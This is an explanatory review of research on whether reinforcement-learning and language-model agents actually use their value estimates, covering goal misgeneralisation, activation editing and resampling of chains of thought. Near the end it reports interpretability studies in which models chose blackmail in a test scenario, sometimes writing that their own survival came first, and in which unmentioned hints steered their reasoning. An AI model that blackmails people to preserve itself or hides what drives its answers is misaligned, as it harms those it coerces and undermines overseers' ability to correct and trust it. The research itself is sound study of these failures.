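In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish three things an explanation might be about. Behaviour is how the agent acts. Outcomes are the measurable consequences, such as expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes, which can be made by the agent or an outside observer, possibly from information the agent does not use when it acts. In these terms, the difference between two of a network's outputs is a prediction and the true value difference concerns outcomes, so neither necessarily explains the agent's behaviour.

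Their example is a self-driving vehicle that passes two junctions. Each has a road sign with an arrow and a distance, and the vehicle follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Every turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles. Both turns lead to equally long routes to the destination, so each is worth 8. At the second junction, the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles. Turning left is worth 9, while turning right takes the vehicle off the map and is worth −1.

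The value difference at the first junction is zero, but the arrow determines which way the vehicle turns. If the vehicle turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow, the Shapley calculation gives the arrow 0.5 for raising the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, and gives the distance zero. When the calculation is applied to the expected return instead, both get zero. At the second junction, the arrow gets the full 5-point difference in expected return between following the sign (9) and turning at random (4).

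The vehicle never uses the distance, which gets credit only for its effect on the predicted return. Someone who doesn't know which junction the vehicle has reached would predict a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Either "10 miles" or the right-hand arrow is enough to lower that prediction to 8, so the two share the change of −0.5 equally and each gets −0.25.

A second example, from noughts and crosses, shows why it matters whether the prediction is a state value or an action value. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent and has to block a winning line. Since every game ends in a draw, the state value is zero everywhere, and no square gets any credit for the prediction, although the opponent's two threatening squares get the most credit for the outcome. Action values would reveal the threat, because if a loss counts as −1, blocking is worth 0 and every other move −1. Beechey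 and colleagues note that one could analyse predictions of action values in the same way.

### What the values do in different kinds of agent

A greedy agent's choice in a given state depends only on the order of its action values, but their sizes matter during training because they are used to compute the targets for earlier states. Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 1, which ends the episode, or open a door to a room where one action earns 1.5 and the other earns nothing. With γ close to 1, it should open the door. If a fault halved the action values in the room throughout training, the agent would still choose correctly once inside. But the target for opening the door would be about 0.75, so the agent would learn to take the coin.

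A large action gap in a greedy agent shows that its choice is robust to changes in the values. With values of 0.80 and −0.90, each could shift by almost 0.85 without changing which button the agent presses. This is true even if both estimates are wrong, so it is a fact about the agent, not the game. The values determine the action just as completely when the gap is small, since a greedy agent takes the higher-valued action even if it leads by only 0.001.

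Agents that turn their values into action probabilities do use the sizes, and take an action more often the further it leads the others.

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the program makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than the critic estimated. After training, the critic no longer affects the actor's choices.

A PPO critic usually outputs only a state value, so finding the value difference between two actions requires comparing the states they lead to. A large difference shows that the critic's estimates favour one action. It also suggests that training pushed the actor towards that action, if the critic made similar estimates during training. It doesn't show that the actor compared the two actions. IBRL is an exception, because it uses its critic while it acts.

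MuZero, a search-based agent that plays board games and Atari games, learns a model of its environment and uses it to try out sequences of moves before it acts. A network estimates the value of the state at the end of each sequence. MuZero averages these estimates for each move along the path and uses the averages to guide later sequences towards promising moves. In the usual design, another network output guides which moves it tries first, and when it acts, it favours the move it explored most.

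A large difference between the averages after the search is good evidence about the decision, because those averages directed the search. It is much weaker evidence when it appears only in the network's first estimates. Suppose the network first values move A at 0.6 and move B at 0.1, but the search finds that A loses three moves later. A's average drops to −0.5 and the program plays B. An explanation based on the first estimates would favour the move that the program rejected. A single estimate also has little effect in a long search. If 200 sequences pass through a move, changing one of their final estimates by 1 shifts the average by only 0.005, unless the change redirects later sequences.

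### The same values from different cues

Even when values cause an action, they don't show what the values themselves depend on. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far right. Every level ends with both the coin and a long wall. Suppose the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could produce this rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

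If the coin is always beside a wall in training, a network whose value estimate rises by 2 points when both are present could be adding 1 point for each. It could also add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three networks output the same value in every training level, so rollouts in those levels can confirm the 2-point rise but can't show how the network divides it between the coin and the wall. If someone moves the coin away from the wall, the coin alone adds 1 point in the first network, 3 in the second and nothing in the third.

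The same applies to differences between actions. Two agents could both value "right" above "left" by the correct amount throughout training, one because the coin is to the right and the other because the wall is. On training levels, measuring the accuracy of their values or replacing their actions would give identical results. If the coin were behind them, the first agent would turn back and the second would keep running. Telling them apart requires changing the scene, as Atrey and colleagues did by rearranging the bricks in Breakout.

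An agent's value estimates can also be right in training because it has memorised the levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on 100 levels, both completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. The value estimate of an agent trained this way rose smoothly through a level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained.

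### When an agent pursues the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents do when cues that always appeared together in training are separated. They define goal misgeneralisation as when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended reward. They trained PPO agents on four games and then changed the games.

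| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran to the end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
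| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The game with keys and chests shows how a value estimate that is correct in one setting can lead to bad decisions in another. The agent earns a reward only by opening a chest, and each chest needs a key. When keys were scarce, each key let the agent open another chest, so a high value for fetching one would have been correct. When keys were plentiful, half of them were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

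In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. The coin had some effect even on the agent that had only seen it at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report that this agent missed the coin less often than it would be expected to if it couldn't see it.

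They then examined the actor and the critic separately. They fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the end of the level, where the agent usually collects the coin.

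To find out whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent that followed this estimate would have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. But the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor behaved as if the goal was to move right, while the critic's estimates fitted the goal of reaching the wall.

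This is direct evidence against the judgement reading for this agent, because its behaviour contradicted its value estimates. The test was limited because no training level had a wall that the agent could walk through, and because the critic estimated the values of states, not of actions. The actor and critic may well agree in ordinary levels, but that agreement would come from training in the same levels, not from the actor following the critic. They could disagree in the unfamiliar situations where a supervisor most needs to know what the agent will do.

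### Editing features inside a CoinRun agent

The CoinRun agent of Hilton and colleagues is a single network with one output for the state value and nine for the probabilities of its actions. All ten share every earlier layer. The researchers first traced the value estimate to features in a hidden layer. If a is the list of the layer's activations and F turns them into a value, the contribution of activation i is

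aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

To find activation i's contribution, one scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual strength, averages how sensitive the value is to activation i along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual value and the value when every activation in the layer is zero. Hilton and colleagues grouped activations with similar patterns of contribution and found features that responded to coins, to buzzsaws that kill the agent, and to enemies moving left or right.

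Their maps also showed errors in the value estimate. Once, the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. Another time, it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour. This is only weak evidence for the forecast reading, because each error lasted one step and a change in the state value need not favour any particular action.

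They then edited the network. To blind it to a feature with direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored that direction in the activations:

a → a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by the cause of failure.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
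| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mostly increased the failures it was meant to increase. Enemies can change direction, which may explain why failures caused by those moving right also rose in the last row. The edited agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, more than the edited agent did, so the edited agent must have had some other way to detect them.

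The experiment shows that a feature found through the value estimate also affects the agent's actions. It doesn't show that the value estimate causes those actions, because the edited layer feeds both the value output and the action output. Removing the buzzsaw feature might lower the agent's tendency to jump and raise its estimated chance of success without either change causing the other. Because of the network's design, deleting the value output after training would leave the nine action probabilities unchanged.

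### Editing an agent's plans

Agents can also represent what they are going to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike MuZero, the agent has no separate model of the game, but its network goes through three rounds of calculation before each move. Guez et al. and Taufeeque et al. had previously found that agents of this type play better with extra time to calculate.

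Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes that read the same information from the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of calculation.

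They then tested whether these plans affect behaviour. They used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without these edits, the agent used the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for a particular move to the activations for a square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route.

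| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence about causes than a saliency map provides, because changing a specific internal representation changed the agent's behaviour in the predicted way. The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so it may have worked partly by steering the agent away from each square in turn. But in their examples, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to follow the long way.

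However, the edits changed the agent's plan for where to go, not its estimate of the reward for going there. An agent could form that plan by comparing the values of the two routes, or by following a rule that connects boxes to targets without estimating reward. Either kind of agent would respond to the edits in the same way.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a 2023 study by Turner and co-authors, also steered an agent by editing its activations, again targeting goals instead of value estimates. A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, used a game in which the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach a gem. A fixed order like this could help separate values from plans, since a researcher knows which key should be most valuable at each stage.

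### Changing the value and holding the rest fixed

To settle whether the differences reflect how an agent decides, a researcher could change one of the agent's internal value estimates, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see whether the choice follows. Suppose an agent is about to press "up", with internal values of 0.80 for "up" and −0.90 for "down". The researcher raises the value of "down" in small steps without changing the network's representation of the ball and the paddle. If the agent chooses by comparing values, it should switch when "down" passes 0.80. If it picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their values, "down" should become steadily more likely.

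The experiment needs controls to rule out other explanations. Raising both values by the same amount should not change the agent's choice. A random edit of the same size should not have the same effect as the original edit. If it does, the switch may only mean that the edit damaged the network. It also helps to change the scene while holding the internal values at their old levels. If the agent still reacts to the new scene, part of its decision does not depend on those values.

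By design, DQN's outputs determine which action the agent chooses, while a separate critic's output does not. It is still unknown whether an actor, or any other network that outputs only actions, has value estimates of its own and uses them to choose. Neither the CoinRun edits nor the Sokoban edits answer this.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Represented but Not Used*, which used three language models as agents. Each model receives a text description of its situation and replies with an action. In one task, the agent has to cross a five-by-five grid within 24 steps, but it sees only the four neighbouring cells and has to remember the rest. The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest path that would remain after it, given what the agent had seen so far. They then trained a linear probe to read the values of all four moves from the model's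 activations.

In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states. A second task used a simulated online shop, where the researchers estimated each action's value from 40 continuations. There, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

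A probe can predict values from information that the network itself never combines into a value. This probe worked even where an obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't simply using the straight-line distance to the goal. But the researchers could also decode the map from the activations, so the probe may have partly computed the values from the map.

Next, they edited the activations along the probe's direction, enough to change the values the probe read by a chosen amount. This had little effect on the model's choice. Larger edits along the same direction shifted the choice at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern. Under the intervention reading, these values were mostly not part of the decision.

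A different kind of edit worked better. In the grid, Luo and colleagues compared the model's activations in matched scenes where a cell was either blocked or free. They fitted a matrix B to predict the change in activations, Δh, from the change in values, Δv, by minimising

Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where w weights the comparisons and λ keeps B small. To raise the value of a move, they added B times the desired change to the activations. In the later layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the higher-valued move more consistently than the probe's direction did. Neither random directions nor a version of B fitted to shuffled data had the same consistent effect.

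The researchers also used the probe to pick a move and the matrix to push the model towards it while it acted. On 100 new maps, the share of successful runs rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model, and from 58% to 64% and 59% to 68% for the other two. The last two gains are only six and nine maps. Some of the improvement may also have come from replacing any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the probe's best valid move.

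The experiment therefore meets only half of the requirement, because the edits changed choices but did not hold the rest of the network fixed. When a cell changes from free to blocked, the model's representation of the map changes as well as the values of the moves, and B captures whatever changes along with the values. The edit could have worked by making the model treat a free cell as blocked. It could also have acted directly on the choice of move, which would fit its stronger effect in the later layers, closer to the output. A probe can read the map from the same activations, so a stricter test could count only the changes of choice from edits that left the probe's reading of the map unchanged.

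## Value differences in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train the model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, including any tool results. The action can be a single token, a sentence or a whole tool call, such as a web search, depending on what the researcher wants to study. The reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

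Training often produces no action values. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that advantage. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CARL* that this treats all steps as equally important.

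Researchers therefore have to measure the value of a step by keeping the text up to that step, letting the model finish many times, and counting how often it succeeds. These continuations are rollouts without discounting, so the value is a success rate. It is specific to the model's own policy at the level of randomness used for sampling. Returning to an earlier state is easy when the state is only text, but if the agent edits files or calls tools, researchers also need to restore its environment.

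Suppose 80 of 100 continuations succeed after one step and 50 of 100 after its alternative. The difference is 0.30, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.064

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.43. Smaller differences are much more expensive to measure. When success rates are near 50%, about 770 continuations per step give an interval that extends 0.05 either way, and a study of that size would detect a true difference of 0.05 only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 per step.

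Scanning a whole answer for its most important step can also make a step look important by chance. If an answer has 144 sentences and the true success rate stays at 50% throughout, estimating that rate from 100 continuations at each point would typically produce a largest jump between neighbouring sentences of about 20 percentage points.

### Pivotal tokens

An early example of this approach is the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model from Microsoft. The report analyses a response by another model, GPT-4o, to a maths problem it solves 31% of the time. The researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token and called a token pivotal if it changed the success rate by at least 0.2. With that many samples, the standard error of a change is at most about 0.03, so a change of 0.2 or more is very unlikely to be noise.

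The word "negative" turned a probable failure into a probable success, although the model assigned a higher probability to "product" (0.66, against 0.31 for "negative"). The success rate before the word is the average of the success rates after each possible next word, weighted by the words' probabilities. Since "negative" raised the success rate and the two words account for almost all the probability, "product" must lower it.

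In the terms used for other agents, the success rate before a token is a state value, the rate after it is an action value, and the change is an advantage. If a token has probability p, and success is D more likely after it than after the average alternative, then

change in success rate = (1 − p) × D

For "negative", the change is 69% of D. For a token that the model picks 99% of the time, it is 1% of D. So even if any other token would ruin the answer, a choice that the model almost always gets right can be pivotal only in the rare answer where the model gets it wrong.

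To save samples, the researchers compare the success rates at the two ends of a passage instead of testing every token. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, the search drops the passage; otherwise it splits the passage in two and repeats the test on each half, down to single tokens. The search can miss pivotal tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 and another lowers it back to 0.5, the rates at the two ends match, so the search drops the passage and misses both tokens. The method also works only on questions with checkable answers, and the researchers used only those that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in easier or harder questions.

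Phi-4's developers used the results to train it on pairs of better and worse tokens. Adding this stage before a later one raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 77.6 to 80.4, and on the science questions of GPQA from 52.4 to 56.1. The comparison leaves out the whole stage instead of replacing the pivotal tokens with random ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right tokens.

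### Resampling whole sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled sentences instead of tokens. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, on ten maths problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and sampled 100 continuations from the start of every sentence.

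A new sample often begins with the same sentence in other words, which reveals little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only continuations whose first sentence T differs in meaning from the original sentence S. A sentence's counterfactual importance is

D[ answers when T replaces S ‖ answers when S stays ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures a change in the distribution of answers, not in their value. A sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another can score high even though the success rate stays at zero.

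Sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step had the highest counterfactual importance, above those that recall facts or calculate. In one problem, the model has to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which overlooks a leading zero. The expected success rate falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer, 19.

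An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. It misses the role of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. Calculations look most important under this method.

Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with two measures taken inside the network. Sentences that received the most attention from certain parts of the network tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. The effects of blocking attention to a sentence had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampled effects, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in the resampling explains some of the mismatch. Blocking attention also measures only a sentence's direct effect, while resampling includes indirect effects too.

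### Separating the choice from later luck

An agent that takes several turns may succeed or fail because of its current action or because of what happens afterwards. In *CARL*, Shen and colleagues remove the later randomness by defining a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the model samples its next action and then always writes the most likely token. They measured criticality in 294 states from 70 tasks in which an agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. In more than half the states, the choice of action made almost no difference. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success.

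States before the agent searched or visited a page were more critical than those before it summarised a page or gave its answer. However, a poor search may matter less for an agent that later rephrases its query than for one that always follows its most likely continuation.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, keep the later randomness and measure it separately. They sample several actions from the same text, then sample several continuations after each action. If x is the text so far, z is the reward and Q(x,a) is the average reward after action a, the variance splits into two parts:

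Var(z) = variance of Q(x,a) between actions + average variance of z after a given action

The second part is continuation noise, the variation in reward that comes from what happens after the action. If half the continuations succeed after every action, the rewards vary as much as when half the actions always succeed and half always fail, but the choice of action matters only in the second case. Chen and colleagues found an example of the first kind in an agent that correctly declined to call a missing tool in every sampled run. Its rewards still switched between 0 and 1 because of what it did later.

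The estimate needs a correction for small samples. With ten continuations per action and a success rate of 50%, chance alone adds 0.025 to the variance between actions, about as much as the largest differences in the experiment.

Their definition of a critical state has three conditions. A local reward, which scores the step within a few turns, must capture every way the action affects the final result. The best action must beat the average of a reference policy by a set margin, so that there is room to improve. The expected local reward must also differ among the actions the model actually takes, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. The definition identifies states where training would help, so it excludes a vital decision that the model already makes correctly every time.

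The variance measure was tested on two tasks from a tool-use benchmark. In one, a tool the agent needs becomes available one turn late, and in the other, the user supplies a necessary detail one turn late. The agent was trained on the turn before the missing item arrives in some runs and on the turn after it in others.

| Task and trained turn | Variance between actions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after |
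|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, turn before | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing tool, turn after | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing detail, turn before | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing detail, turn after | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both tasks, training helped more at the turn with the higher variance. The result for the missing tool is large and held across four training runs. But choosing between the two turns at random would pick the better one in both tasks a quarter of the time, and the researchers trained each of the lower-ranked turns only once. They also say that the experiment tests which turn to choose, not whether the size of the variance predicts the size of the gain.

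Better training is indirect evidence that value differences identify the decisions that matter. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) argues that when a benchmark checks only the final state, the number of turns that receive credit matters more than which turns receive it. It recommends shuffling the same amounts of credit among the turns as a control.

### Low entropy or high entropy

Sampling is slow, so researchers look for a faster way to tell whether a choice matters. Some use policy entropy, but they disagree about whether low entropy marks a critical state, as Huang and colleagues hold, or high entropy does, as Shen and colleagues hold.

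Part of the disagreement comes from training. Huang and colleagues used a maximum-entropy agent, whose objective favors acting randomly wherever the choice is harmless. If such an agent has learned the optimal policy and its temperature is 0.2, it takes the better of two actions 99.3% of the time when their values differ by 1, and half the time when they are equal. Low entropy then marks the choices that matter. A language model that is still learning to search may give two queries similar probabilities because it hasn't yet learned that only one of them finds the right page. Its entropy is then high even though the choice matters a great deal.

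The two papers also weight actions differently. Huang and colleagues' value-based measure gives every action equal weight, while Shen and colleagues weight each action by how often the model takes it. The table shows the effect for two actions, A and B, with different success rates.

| Situation | Success after A, B | Probability of A | Entropy | Best minus mean | Standard deviation under the model's own choices |
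|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1, 0 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Undecided | 1, 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong and confident | 1, 0 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two equally good wordings | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A harmless habit | 1, 1 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first three situations, the stakes are the same and best minus mean is 0.50, but the standard deviation under the model's own choices is five times as high when the model is undecided. A model that nearly always takes the same action has low entropy and a low standard deviation under its own choices, whatever the stakes. Some agreement between entropy and the *CARL* measure therefore follows from how they are calculated.

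Entropy and criticality are moderately related. Shen and colleagues report that high-criticality states tended to have higher entropy than low-criticality ones, with a Cliff's delta of 0.42. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen high-criticality state would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71% of the time. In training, branching at random states instead of high-entropy ones lowered the agent's average F1 score from 58.4 to 56.2.

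Entropy is a noisier signal for single tokens, because a model may be uncertain about punctuation or about which of two synonyms to use. *ARES* (2025) found that average entropy over a short window identifies important tokens better than single-token entropy, but that windows of 16 to 32 tokens dilute the signal. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes high-entropy tokens as "forks" in the reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses "pivotal" for words such as "first" and "thus", which tend to have high entropy. It uses the term for a word's logical role, rather than for a measured change in success as the Phi-4 report does.

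*LLMs for Game Theory* (2026) compared a language model's entropy with the quality of its moves in 500 positions from a board game. The rank correlation was −0.47, so the model's moves tended to be worse when its entropy was higher. This doesn't show that more was at stake in the high-entropy positions, since entropy can be high when a model is choosing between two poor moves with the same value.

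Low entropy can also mark a serious mistake. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect answers to maths problems, chose 32-token passages with low or high average entropy, and sampled 64 continuations from just before each passage. In their 4-billion-parameter model, continuations of incorrect answers succeeded 7% of the time when they began before low-entropy passages and 16% of the time when they began before high-entropy ones. For correct answers, the rates were 58% and 39%, respectively.

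These figures are state values, so they don't by themselves show how much the next choice matters. But Yeo and colleagues also found that the model could still recover from the low-entropy passages in failed answers if it didn't follow its confident continuation. Searching only for high entropy would miss these passages, which are the "wrong and confident" cases in the table.

### How repeatable the measurements are

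Two researchers who resample the same steps should get similar results. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, using a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each of 172 turns, Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives, using 16 continuations per action, then repeated this with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

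The two sets of differences had a linear correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. This can happen when a few large differences appear in both sets and noise reorders the many small ones. The rankings agreed better within single episodes, with a median correlation of 0.60, though Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 episodes. The 95% bounds excluded zero at 3 of the 172 turns. Sixteen continuations are too few to estimate the difference reliably at most individual turns, and a list of the "most important steps" may depend heavily on the seed.

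Zhang then tried to rescue 30 failed episodes, using one set of continuations to pick the best alternative action at the turn where the model had been least confident, and a second set to measure how often that action succeeded. The alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. But the gain over applying the same rule at a randomly chosen turn was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The experiment shows that a different action can rescue an episode, but not that low confidence helps to find the right turn.

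### What resampling leaves out

A resampled success rate includes the model's later corrections, so a clear error can score as unimportant. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time, and an arithmetic slip would ruin the answer but the model catches nine such slips in ten. The slip lowers the success rate only to 72%, a difference that would usually go undetected with 100 continuations. A choice can also score as important when neither option is an error. One of the Phi-4 report's pivotal choices was between two valid ways to clear fractions from an equation, and the model was more reliable with one of them.

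The model may also restate removed content. If a researcher replaces a sentence that states a plan, the model may state the same plan two sentences later, and the measured effect will be small. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the content no longer returns. They call the number of interventions this takes resilience, and they measure the effect using only continuations in which the content never returns. Those continuations may differ in other ways. For example, they may tend to be shorter, because a short chain of thought has fewer chances to repeat an idea.

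Value differences are also hard to estimate when the model rarely writes the alternative. If only 5 of 100 samples replace a sentence with one of a different meaning, the estimated success rate after the replacement has a standard error of about 0.22. If none do, the difference can't be estimated, even if an unsampled sentence would have led to a much better answer.

Researchers can write the missing alternative themselves, but the model may respond to it differently than to its own text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into chains of thought that had led to blackmail in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences the model had produced at that point, with the same kind of meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases prevented blackmail altogether.

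### Whether the model reasons with the step

The chain of thought is part of the input to everything the model writes next, so resampling it tests a real cause of the answer. In this respect, resampling gives better evidence than the output of a separate critic, which an actor can ignore. But the researcher calculates the success rates, and the model may not contain any estimate of them. A difference of 0.30 between the success rates for two sentences therefore doesn't show that the model compared the sentences and chose the better one.

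A step can also have no resampled importance even though the model uses it in its reasoning. In the binary-digits problem, the answer depends on the conversion to decimal. But once the model has decided to convert, it will probably do the same calculation in almost every continuation, so resampling attributes the importance to the decision. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty when any one of several steps is enough to produce the same result.

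Sentences that look like reasons for a decision may have little influence on it. In the blackmail scenario, some models wrote that their own survival came before other ethical considerations. Macar and colleagues could remove such statements with about one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed the decision, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more influence. This is good evidence that the statements about survival did not drive the choice, but a tendency towards self-preservation could still affect the network without appearing in the text.

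Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a hint can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied progressively more of each chain, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations at each step. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

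A search for pivotal steps would probably find nothing in a chain of thought where many sentences each have a small effect. If 50 sentences each raise the chance of the hinted answer by one percentage point, together they raise it by 50 points, but detecting any one of these increases would take about 39,000 continuations per step.
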